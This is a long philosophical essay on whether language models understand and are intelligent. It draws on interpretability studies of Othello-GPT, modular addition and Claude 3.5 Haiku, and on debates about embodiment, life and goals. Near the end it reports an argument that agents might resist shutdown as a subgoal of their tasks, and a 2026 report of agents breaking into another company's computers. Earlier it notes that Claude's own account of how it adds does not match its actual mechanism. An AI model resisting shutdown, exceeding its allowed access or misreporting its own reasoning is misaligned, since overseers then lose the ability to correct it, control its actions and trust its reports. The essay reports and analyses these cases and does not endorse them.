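*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes one of the early subjects, a small language model called Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Othello-GPT learned to predict the next move in a game. Its training data contained only lists of moves, such as "E3, D3, C5", with no rules or description of the board.

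*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the version of the model it examined learned from games in which a program had picked legal moves at random, so there was no strategy to copy. There are also far too many possible games to memorise. In one test, the researchers removed every game that began with a particular opening from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, and the model still predicted legal moves in those games.

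A model could do this by keeping track of the board, which isn't easy, since a disc that was black three moves ago may be white now. To check, the researchers used probes. A probe is a small separate program that learns to guess one fact, such as whether square D5 is empty, from the numbers inside the network. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

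score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of numbers inside the network, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A positive score means "yes". Linear probes did badly at telling black discs from white ones. More complicated probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at best, but a sceptic could suspect that a complicated probe was doing much of the work itself.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* resolved this by training probes to identify whether each disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than whether it was black or white. Linear probes then recovered almost the whole board. This result makes sense because the model predicts moves for both players in turn, and the rule about trapping discs is the same for each.

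A probe can still find information that a model never uses. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate simulation. An expert might be able to work out the position of the jet stream from the simulation's numbers even if nothing in the program represents the jet stream. To test whether Othello-GPT uses its internal board, the researchers also edited the model's internal numbers. Suppose Black can play at D6 only because there is a white disc on D5 and a black one on D4. If someone changes the numbers so that D5 registers as black, a model that relies on its internal board should stop predicting D6. In such experiments, the model switched to moves that were legal on the edited board but illegal on the real one.

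In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned to play and learned the layout of the board, which they represented in very similar ways.

Othello has 64 squares, fixed rules and no hidden information, so a model that can keep track of an Othello game can't necessarily keep track of a war or a marriage. But its success with Othello does refute the claim that a system trained only to predict the next token can't have an internal model of what the tokens describe.

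### Adding on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the whole method that a small network had learned for adding numbers on a circle, as on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. Their clock had 113 hours, so 55 + 71 made 13. They trained the network on some of the possible sums and their answers, without explaining the rule.

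The network soon got all the training sums right by memorising them, but it did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The training penalised large parameters, which favours simple solutions, and Beckmann and Queloz report that the networks grokked consistently only under this kind of pressure.

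The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with formulas that many people learn at school:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

For 9 and 5, these give

cos(a + b) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

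sin(a + b) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The angle with this cosine and sine is 60°, which is two o'clock. The network never needs to check whether the total is more than 12, because an angle that goes past a full turn starts again from zero.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score of cos(a + b − c), which is 1 for the correct answer. On a 12-hour clock, if the correct answer is 2, the neighbouring answers 1 and 3 score 0.87. On a 113-hour clock, the neighbours score about 0.998, which is too close to 1 to tell apart reliably. The network therefore does the same sum on several circles at once, with the numbers going round at a different speed on each, and adds up the scores, so that a wrong answer's high score on one circle is offset by a low score on another.

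Nanda and colleagues confirmed their account by inspecting the parameters and disabling parts of the network. They also found that the sudden improvement came from gradual changes. The circular method developed while the memorised answers were still in place, and the network became accurate on new sums once training had removed those answers.

The same objective therefore produced two very different mechanisms in one network, first a list of answers and then a general method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which networks learned different mechanisms for this task when the training settings changed. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds the circular method in a simpler type of network too and explains how it can develop reliably from random starting values.

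### Tracing a computation in Claude

Those networks were tiny, but in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, had released in October 2024. Individual units in such a model usually have many unrelated functions, so the researchers built a replacement that approximates the model's calculations using 30 million "features", which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. For each prompt, they drew a graph of which features influenced which others, then tested it by changing features in Claude itself.

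Researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They found that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", so Claude was not relying only on a memorised reply. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut operating alongside these two steps.

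Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports another experiment, on rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose each word as it went along and look for a rhyme only at the end. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that didn't rhyme.

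The planned word also affected the rest of the line. The "rabbit" features made Claude more likely to write "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Claude may not always plan, or the method may have missed some plans.

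This is still next-token prediction, since Claude produced one token at a time, each from a probability distribution. But it gave "like" a high probability partly because it had already selected "rabbit". So if "only predicting the next token" means that a model never looks further ahead, it is wrong in at least some cases.

### How Claude added, and how it said it added

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Researchers found two main paths running at the same time inside the model. One estimated that the answer was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ended in 5. Together these gave 95.

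The features for adding 6 and 9 were also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude had to predict the year of publication. The first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36 = 1995. One of these features helped produce the final 5, where a memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not have helped. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998.

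When someone asked Claude how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers did not find it in the graph. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and separately learned to add because doing so helped it predict text. If so, Claude imitated a human explanation but not the human method of addition.

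This is a good reason not to treat a model's account of its reasoning as evidence of how it reasons. In a similar case, Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but Anthropic's researchers found no sign that it had. Claude's failure to explain how it adds is not a good reason to deny that it can, since people who catch a ball usually can't explain how they did it either.

The researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Even in those cases, the method captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The examples show that such mechanisms exist in Claude, but they don't show how common the mechanisms are.

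### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use results like these to argue that language models have some understanding. They start from the idea, common among philosophers who study the subject, that understanding means grasping connections. They distinguish three levels of understanding according to what the model connects.

| Level | What the model has to connect | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
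| Conceptual | Different descriptions or pictures of the same thing | The Golden Gate Bridge feature |
| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | Othello-GPT's internal board |
| Principled | Many separate facts, by means of one rule | Addition on a clock |

Some evidence for conceptual understanding comes from a feature that Anthropic's researchers found in an earlier model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages, when a text described the bridge without naming it, and when the model received a picture of it. Similar bridges activated it only weakly. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but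 a test at such an extreme setting tells us less about what the feature normally does.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found that many of the same features were active each time. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with the features for "synonym" from an English prompt, and Claude gave a synonym in whichever language the question was in. So it had something like a single concept of an opposite that it could apply in all three languages.

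State-of-the-world understanding requires a model to connect concepts through facts. For example, the bridge feature might activate a feature for San Francisco through connections that training has strengthened. Othello-GPT is a better example because the facts it has to track change with every move. Towards the end of a game, however, the model seemed to rely less on its internal representation of the board, perhaps because simpler rules were good enough when few empty squares were left.

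Principled understanding requires a rule that replaces separate cases. The network that learned to add on a clock seems a clear example, but so does a pocket calculator, whose circuit also covers every sum with one rule, and hardly anyone thinks a calculator understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network found its rule by compressing examples, whereas engineers gave the calculator its rule. That difference in origin is important, but a calculator built by copying the finished network would add in exactly the same way, and it's not obvious that only one of them would understand addition.

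Beckmann and Queloz also separate crystallized understanding, which a model acquires in training, from fluid understanding, which would let it discover a new rule while working on an unfamiliar problem. The adding network's parameters no longer change, so it has only crystallized understanding. We can't tell from its success whether larger models have fluid understanding.

### A mixture of small rules

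Later studies of Othello-GPT found many rules that apply only in particular situations. One rule updates certain squares only if someone plays at A4 while certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Some units track how far the game has gone and make moves at the edge of the board more likely near the end. Beckmann and Queloz describe this as part of a general pattern, which they call a "motley mix" of mechanisms. A language model handles most tasks by running several methods at once, some much better than others.

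Similarly, language models do ordinary arithmetic using separate checks for whether the answer is even or odd, what its last digit is and roughly how large it is, then give the answer with the most support. They can also recall a fact by several routes. When Claude is asked what sport Michael Jordan plays, one path starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and supports both basketball and football, while another starts from his name and supports only basketball.

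The contrast critics draw between a model's bag of tricks and human understanding isn't always fair. The school method of addition also relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums, and it is a good method because those sums can be combined to add any numbers. Likewise, a set of local rules that gets the Othello board right would still be a way of keeping track of the board. The difference between a set of local rules and a general method matters when none of the rules covers a new case.

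The results for logic are more damaging. Consider this argument.

1. All apples are vegetations.
2. All vegetations are institutions.
3. So some apples are institutions.

The conclusion follows from the premises if there are any apples, although the second premise is absurd. Researchers found a circuit in language models that handles the logical form of such arguments correctly, but also other mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible and can override that circuit. The models were therefore less likely to accept this argument than one about apples and fruit.

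People make the same mistake, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better than models at noticing and overriding a shortcut. They compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. The committee may give the wrong answer even if some members understand the question.

There is some evidence that language models use separate parameters for recitation and reasoning. In one experiment, researchers removed the parameters that affected a model's predictions on only a few kinds of text. The model became much worse at reciting passages and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason and to answer questions about a text it was given. If the model had only been reciting its training data, it would have lost those abilities too.

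### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether good predictions show that a model has discovered what produced the data. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and scientists could use his laws to answer many questions that they couldn't answer with Kepler's.

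Vafa and colleagues trained a network of the type used in language models on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point. If the network had already organised what it learned around Newton's laws, a few examples should have been enough, but it predicted the forces badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its force predictions, they found a different nonsensical one for each group of solar systems.

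They also devised a more general test. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers gave each board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games and looked at how it labelled new ones. If φ(x) is the board that results from moves x, and f(x) is the label that the network gives, the two measures are

respecting the board = P( f(x) = f(y), given that φ(x) = φ(y) )

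distinguishing boards = 1 − P( f(x) = f(y), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(y) )

averaged over many sets of labels. A network that labelled every game 0 would get a perfect score on the first measure and zero on the second, so a good tracker has to do well on both. The networks did poorly. They tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

This result is compatible with the earlier experiments on Othello-GPT. Those experiments showed that the model uses an internal board to choose legal moves. The new test measures whether a network relies on the board when it has to learn a different task, and a network can use the board for legal moves without relying on it for the new task. The result also suggests a weaker version of the hidden premise is true, in which the training objective doesn't determine the mechanism but can influence which distinctions it makes. Two boards with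 the same legal moves require the same prediction, so training does less to make a network distinguish them.

The network seemed to have no single law, only different rules for different cases. This counts against its intelligence more than its failure to find Newton's law does, because Kepler was a real astronomer and didn't find Newton's law either.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *From Kepler to Newton* that the problem lay largely in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones, so the network had to learn which were close together, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues found that a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud in the network's internal map. The network therefore couldn't tell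 how far a planet was from the sun, which it needed to do to find a law about distance.

Liu and colleagues gave their networks positions as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit, as Kepler had. With a very short one, it calculated forces, as Newton had. The reason is that for a short time step Δt,

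next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The planet's acceleration depends only on its current position, so anyone who knows the law of gravity can predict the next position from just the last two. Someone who can see the whole orbit can predict it just as well without the law, by continuing the ellipse.

A critic can object that the researchers already knew Newton's laws when they chose the short history. Liu and colleagues reply that their assumption, that what happens next depends on the present state and not on the distant past, is very general and doesn't involve gravity. Either way, both networks learned to predict orbits, and the length of the history determined which method they used. So good predictions are not enough to show that a network has found the underlying law, but training on prediction doesn't prevent it from finding one.

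### What a critic can still deny

If intelligence depends partly on inner processing, as Block's psychologism holds, then these experiments provide relevant evidence that more conversation with a chatbot could not. They rule out the theory that language models only count which words follow which, because replacing Texas with California inside a table of word counts would not make the table produce "Sacramento". Gilestro similarly argues in *The Mimicry Trap* that such evidence makes crude versions of the mimicry view very hard to defend, but leaves questions about grounding, agency and consciousness open.

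Gilestro challenges critics to say in advance what result would change their minds, and to choose one they would also accept as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. That is a reasonable demand of anyone who says models use only surface patterns, because experiments can test this claim about mechanisms. It is less effective against Searle, who meant his argument to apply to every program, whatever its method. Finding methods like addition on a clock in a model therefore doesn't refute him.

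A critic can also accept that these mechanisms exist but deny that they are about anything, since the adding network would work the same way whatever its numbers stood for. There is a stronger case that the internal board is about Othello, because it changes as the game does. But someone who thinks meaning requires the senses or an intention to communicate will say that it only corresponds to the game, just as a tree's rings correspond to its age without being a thought about it. Probing the network can't settle this disagreement, because both sides expect the same results.

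The critic's best empirical objection is that researchers have traced only a few short calculations. Lindsey and colleagues used simple prompts and a small model from 2024, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it took a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. Newer models can produce thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. The experiments on rhymes and capitals don't show what Claude was doing when it constructed its counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, so a critic can accept their results and still doubt that the proof came from understanding operators.

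## Whether intelligence needs goals, a body or life

Someone can accept everything researchers have found inside language models and still say that processing information isn't enough for intelligence. Some philosophers think an intelligent being also needs a body with practical skills. Others think it has to be alive, or that it needs goals of its own. If any of them is right, a machine could reason very well and still be a mimic.

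### Dreyfus on practical skill

In 1956 a group of researchers at Dartmouth College started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The resulting programme, which *Philosophy of AI* calls classical AI, modelled thinking as the application of rules to symbols. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked it in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

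1. Intelligent action depends on a sense of what matters in a situation.
2. That sense comes from a background of bodily skills, needs and customs, which nobody could write out as facts and rules.
3. A computer can use only the facts and rules that someone has written out for it.
4. So a computer can't act intelligently.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later used driving as an example. An instructor may tell a beginner to change gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine, the slope and the traffic, and usually can't say how. The instructor could add rules for hills and busy roads, but the beginner would then need to know when to apply them. Further rules would raise the same problem, so at some point the beginner must see what to do without a rule.

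Dreyfus also criticised Schank's restaurant program. It could work out that an angry customer hadn't eaten his hamburger, but not whether the waitress was wearing clothes or had walked to the table backwards. People know such things without having learned them as separate facts.

AI researchers met a related difficulty, the frame problem. If a waiter moves a cup, the coffee in it moves too but its price stays the same, and a program has to work this out without checking everything it knows. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes a more general problem of relevance. To search for a solution, you first have to decide which features of the situation matter. But making that decision is also a problem, and you would first have to decide what matters to solving it.

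Dreyfus was largely right about classical AI. Projects that spent decades entering everyday facts by hand never produced a program with ordinary common sense. He was worse at judging what programs could do without it. A chess program beat him in 1967, and thirty years later another beat the world champion, mostly by searching through enormous numbers of positions.

### Systems that learn without explicit rules

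Premise 3 isn't true of language models, which learn from examples instead. Chai and Railton (2026) note in *Agency in Humans and AI* that many theorists in the 1960s thought only innate rules could explain how people produce and understand endless new sentences. Language models now write fluently about almost anything, which rule-based programs never managed. Current chatbots can also answer commonsense questions, such as whether the waitress was wearing clothes.

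In 1950, Turing distinguished two senses of "rule". Rules of conduct, such as "stop at red lights", are instructions that a person can follow, while laws of behaviour, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak", describe how a body works. Dreyfus's argument is about rules of conduct. A neural network does follow rules in the sense that a computer carries out its arithmetic step by step, but its multiplications are more like laws of behaviour, and a skilled driver's brain presumably obeys laws of that kind too.

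In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus thought neural networks more promising than classical AI, but doubted that they would generalise as people do. He repeated a legend about an army network that had learned to pick out photographs of woods with tanks hidden in them. In the story, the network failed on new photographs because the original pictures of tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy one, and it had learned to distinguish the weather. Dreyfus concluded that a network would detect the similarities we notice only if it had something like our bodies, needs and emotions.

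Chatbots are good evidence against this as a claim about conversation. People's writing reflects what they find relevant, and a model can learn a lot of that from the text without having needs such as hunger. Networks sometimes generalise in strange ways, but fewer of their mistakes now look like failures of common sense.

Dreyfus's argument is more convincing for physical skill. A chatbot can explain how to ride a bicycle, but a person can do that without being able to ride. But the argument doesn't rule out physical skill in all machines, because engineers can train a robot's neural network by trial and error, without writing the skill down as rules.

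### Whether a thinker needs a body

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that demanding a body is a prejudice in favour of humans. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their examples. We would call an alien intelligent even if it spoke to us only by radio, and we would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser, and his paralysis didn't make him less intelligent.

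Will Conner objected in the comments there that Hawking did have a body and acted on his own initiative. He also thought Chen and colleagues had missed the usual reason for requiring a body, which is that an intelligent system needs to act, get feedback from its surroundings and adjust. He said nobody serious thinks the body has to be human, since people call some molluscs intelligent.

The examples also show only that someone can lose movement and remain intelligent, not that anyone could become intelligent without a body. Hawking could walk until he was a young man, and a brain in a vat may once have been in a skull. Turing mentioned Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind as a small child, as evidence that a learner needs only some means of communicating with a teacher. But Keller understood her first word, "water", while water was running over her hand.

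Conner is right about feedback, but a body is only one way to get it. Chai and Railton describe every action as a kind of experiment, because its result may differ from what the agent expected. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it learned better as they removed human guidance. AlphaZero got feedback from its moves without having a body. A coding agent similarly gets feedback when it runs a program and reads the error message.

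So acting may be very important for becoming intelligent, at least in some fields. This supports giving machines something to act on, but it doesn't show that they need biological bodies, or that a system that has already learned must keep acting to count as intelligent.

### The argument from life

Jaeger argues that machines lack autopoiesis, or self-manufacture, which even bacteria have. A robot body would therefore not answer his objection.

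A living cell builds its own proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only because the cell keeps its interior in the right chemical condition, using a membrane and pumps that it also built. Each process depends on the others. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting and drawing up wax, but it doesn't build its own wick.

1. General intelligence requires the ability to set goals of one's own.
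2. Only a system that has to make and maintain itself can set goals of its own, because only for such a system is anything at stake.
3. A computer program doesn't make or maintain itself. People supply its instructions, data, hardware and objective.
4. So a program can only imitate general intelligence.

Jaeger therefore proposes to rename artificial intelligence "algorithmic mimicry". He would also drop the term "AI agent", because he thinks an algorithm always acts on behalf of someone else. If people ever create artificial general intelligence, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

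The second premise has some appeal. When a bacterium swims towards sugar, the sugar is good for it whether or not anyone is watching, and without food it will die. By contrast, you can store a program, delete it and load it again next year, and it will run as well as before. The philosopher Tom Cochrane makes a similar point in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026). A hungry person buys a sandwich because she cares about her hunger. Cochrane thinks AI agents are unlikely to care about anything in this independent way, because their activity doesn't come from keeping themselves alive.

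Jaeger also points out that in a cell, the enzymes that read the genes are products of those genes, so the equivalents of hardware and software keep producing each other. Computer designers deliberately separate the two so that the same chip can run any program. Jaeger also says that organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce or misleading and most problems have no clear definition, while an algorithm operates in a "small world" of data and rules that someone else has defined. He argues that the frame problem can't come up in a small world, because nothing there is more relevant than anything else.

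Unlike computers, cells build themselves, but it isn't obvious why thinking should require hardware that does. Your brain has to stay alive while you follow an argument, but it doesn't follow the argument by rebuilding itself.

Recent systems have weakened the claim about small worlds. In 2023 Jaeger listed seven marks of general intelligence and said he thought algorithms could handle reasoning, problem solving and some learning, but not common sense, ambiguity, new representations or setting their own goals. Chatbots now handle vague requests and explain puns, and Othello-GPT developed an internal representation of the board, which its training data never described. Jaeger would answer that such patterns were already hidden in the data, but the law of gravity was also hidden in astronomers' data, and finding it took intelligence. He has a better answer to the proof about invariant subspaces,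 since a mathematical problem is well defined even when it is very hard. Setting goals remains the hardest item on his list for defenders of machine intelligence to answer.

### Goals and interests

A system has a goal if it works towards some result and changes what it does when something gets in the way. It has an interest if things can go well or badly for it. People usually have both, so the two are easy to confuse.

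A heat-seeking missile has a simple goal, which is to hit a plane. It turns when the plane turns, and destroys itself if it succeeds. Nothing about this is good for the missile. A man in a coma does have an interest in being kept warm, although he isn't pursuing anything.

Self-maintenance is a plausible requirement for having interests, since it's hard to see what could be bad for a system that feels nothing and doesn't have to do anything to stay in existence. But the missile example suggests that a system can have a goal without maintaining itself. Jaeger could rightly say that the missile's goal belongs to the air force, but that changes the question from whether the machine pursues a goal to whose goal it is.

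Human goals also pose a problem for premise 2. A hunger striker risks death for a political cause, and that goal is still her own. Jaeger treats most self-sacrifice among organisms as a way of helping relatives or others of the same species, and suicide as a tragic exception. He could reply that people developed the ability to have goals by keeping themselves alive and can now use it for other purposes. That seems likely, but it only explains how people came to have goals and leaves open whether something else could come to have them differently.

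*Desire homuncularism* discusses a more radical idea from Dennett's later work, that a system can only really care about something if its parts care too. Unlike transistors, nerve cells have to keep themselves alive. But they are made of molecules, which don't care about anything. If caring can start in a cell, then it doesn't always require caring parts, and Dennett's idea needs a further reason why caring can start in cells but not in computers.

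The neuroscientist Anil Seth has also argued that life matters. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) introduces his prize-winning 2025 essay, "The Mythology of Conscious AI". The essay is about consciousness, so it could count against machine intelligence only if we also assume that nothing can be intelligent without being conscious.

*What Artificial Intelligence Is Missing* (2025) conflates the two subjects when it compares AI to a motorcycle that outruns a horse but lacks the spark of life. It also says that AI systems "have no goals — only loss functions to optimize". A loss function is the quantity that training reduces. As the comparison with natural selection showed, the trained model needn't pursue that reduction itself. We can only find out whether it pursues anything else by looking at what it does and how.

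People are poor judges of whether a chatbot they are talking to wants anything. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) suggests that throughout human evolution, only living creatures with something to lose could converse fluently, so our brains treat fluent replies as a sign of such a creature. This would explain why people say a chatbot wants something even when they believe it has no inner life. If Macrine is right, the feeling that a chatbot wants something is weak evidence that it does, whether or not the feeling happens to be correct.

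### Agency without intelligence, or intelligence without agency

Jaeger denies that machines have either agency or intelligence, but the philosopher Luciano Floridi thinks they have agency but no intelligence. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) wrote that we have made it possible to act successfully without needing to understand or think. He used a thin notion of agency. A sea wave changes the beach, but it can't learn to do so better. ChatGPT can learn to do better, because training with rewards improves its behaviour, and Floridi thought this was enough to make it a new kind of agent.

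He argued that it was not intelligent because it works on the form of texts and not on their meaning. As evidence, he cited ChatGPT's silly answer when he asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter, and its trouble with simple mathematics. These failures were real in early 2023, but they can't support the same conclusion about models that now prove new theorems.

Gilestro summarises Floridi's argument as follows. Intelligence requires processing meanings, and language models process only form, so they aren't intelligent. Gilestro calls this tautological, because once someone accepts the premises, nothing a model does could count against the conclusion. That is true of every valid argument, so it isn't a fault by itself. The difficulty is with the second premise, because Floridi needs an independent way to find out whether a system processes only form, and Gilestro says Floridi never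 describes a result that would show he was wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement for one of his lectures, Floridi would rather ask what kind of agency AI has than whether it "really" thinks. That changes the subject, though perhaps in a way that is useful for lawyers.

Other critics doubt the first half of Floridi's thesis, that artificial systems can be agents. Wong (2025) complains that writers on the subject, including Floridi, simply assume this. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles meet all the criteria for agency that Floridi helped to develop (interacting with the surroundings, changing state without outside prompting, and adapting) but still aren't agents. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* almost reverses Floridi's view. It denies that ChatGPT lacks intelligence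 but questions whether it is an agent, since an agent should be something that an action can be "up to".

Chen and colleagues also think that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine as a system that gives accurate answers but only when someone asks. They admit that current models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task.

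Conner thought this example settled the question far too quickly. He found it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and pursue them, and he thought that saying an oracle would be intelligent denies this without an argument.

How intelligently someone pursues a goal doesn't depend on who set it. Suppose an army conscripts a mathematician and orders her to break a cipher. She didn't choose the task and may hate it, but she shows as much intelligence in breaking the cipher as she would if she had chosen it. A critic can answer that she has plenty of other goals, such as going home, and that she became intelligent while pursuing her own goals. That may be true, but her wish to go home doesn't help explain how she broke the cipher.

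The oracle does need modest goals. To answer a hard question, it has to decide what to work out first, notice when an approach is failing and try something else. So Conner's requirement is reasonable if "new goals" means intermediate steps like these. If he means that the system must decide for itself what is worth doing, the example of the mathematician is a good reason to doubt that intelligence requires it.

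### Where goals come from

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it pursues to achieve another goal. A goal is "assigned" if someone else set it, so the term describes the goal's origin.

| Goal | Does it serve a further goal of the agent's? | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| A coding agent's goal of fixing a bug | No | The user |
| Its plan to install a missing program first | Yes, fixing the bug | The agent's own reasoning |
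| A child's desire for sweets | No | Natural selection |
| An adult's desire to treat people fairly | No | Upbringing and reflection |

Cochrane argues that a subgoal formed by an AI means nothing apart from the human aims behind it. He compares this to running past a defender in football, which has no point unless the player is trying to score. The run does get its point from the larger goal, but a subgoal can show intelligence even if the goal it serves came from someone else. A player whose manager has told him to score still has to see the gap and time the run, and we credit the player with that, not the manager.

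Final goals are a harder case. If a goal isn't your own when something outside you put it there, then people have very few goals of their own. Nobody decides to like sugar or to fear falling. Parents deliberately teach their children to be honest, and sometimes to become doctors.

Defenders of the argument from life can reply that natural selection had no plans for us, whereas an AI's developers do have plans for it. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, act for purposes. But he says these purposes are currently imposed from outside, whereas organisms have their own. He doesn't attribute this difference to living matter. He thinks AI systems could come to have their own purposes too, and sees "tiny hints" of this already.

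Upbringing shows that a goal can be someone's own even if other people deliberately planned for them to have it. Suppose a woman becomes a doctor because her parents wanted it. If at forty she still thinks it worth doing, would defend it in an argument and would give it up if she changed her mind, the goal is surely hers. Chai and Railton point out that people and other natural agents form and change their final goals as well as their plans. This suggests that a goal becomes an agent's own partly through what the agent can do with it, such as weighing it against other goals and revising it. That standard is demanding, but being alive isn't part of it.

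It does create a problem for Jaeger's bacterium, which can't reconsider whether to go on living. Jaeger would say the bacterium's goal is its own because it arises from how the bacterium maintains itself. "Its own" can be used in either sense. But the bacterium's kind of ownership has little to do with intelligence, since Jaeger himself says it requires no thought, whereas the doctor's kind involves intelligence because she has to reason about what she values.

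Self-preservation can occur even in something that isn't alive. Fourie (2025) uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. Something is necessary in this sense if an end can't be achieved without it, as a saw must be hard to cut wood. Fourie argues that advanced AI systems get their ends from design, training and deployment, and that subgoals such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown can follow from those ends. An agent can't finish a week-long task if someone switches it off partway through, so it might resist being switched off without having any interest in its own survival. According to Jaeger, by contrast, an organism's primary goal is to stay alive, and most of its other goals serve that one.

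In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini argues that digital systems could develop agency of the biological kind without being very intelligent. If so, a machine could have its own goals and still be stupid, as many organisms are.

### AI agents in 2026

Gilestro distinguishes three cases that people often discuss as one. A language model that has only learned to predict text has no goals of its own. A chatbot's further training and instructions make it behave as if it had goals. An agent with tools, memory and a planning loop comes closer to pursuing goals independently. The software that runs this loop, which *Agentic Large Language Models* calls a harness, lets the agent continue without a person approving every step.

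Chai and Railton suggest describing such a system by seven capacities that it can have to different degrees, because asking only whether it is an agent hides a lot of detail. The system can represent its surroundings, direct itself towards goals, expect certain results from its actions, choose between actions, plan, learn from unexpected results, and do all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room has several of these capacities to a small degree. So does a sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place to settle but can't plan. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a similar set of capacities that also includes acting for reasons.

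A coding agent would do well on planning and fairly well on learning within a task, since it can read an error message and change its approach. It would do badly on choosing what to work on. Chai and Railton conclude that people still specify the goals of most AI systems, leaving the systems free only to form subgoals and carry out plans.

That freedom has been considerable. In 2026, agents on long tasks sometimes adopted subgoals that nobody had assigned. Information Age reports that these included breaking into another company's computers.

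An unassigned subgoal of this kind is good evidence of planning. To break into a computer to finish a task, an agent has to work out that something on that computer would help and find a way past its security. Anyone who says the system only repeats familiar text has to explain how it did this in a situation nobody had prepared it for. But the incident is weak evidence of a final goal, because the assigned task can explain it. Shea says that even agents that start pursuing goals their makers didn't want lack purposes of their own.

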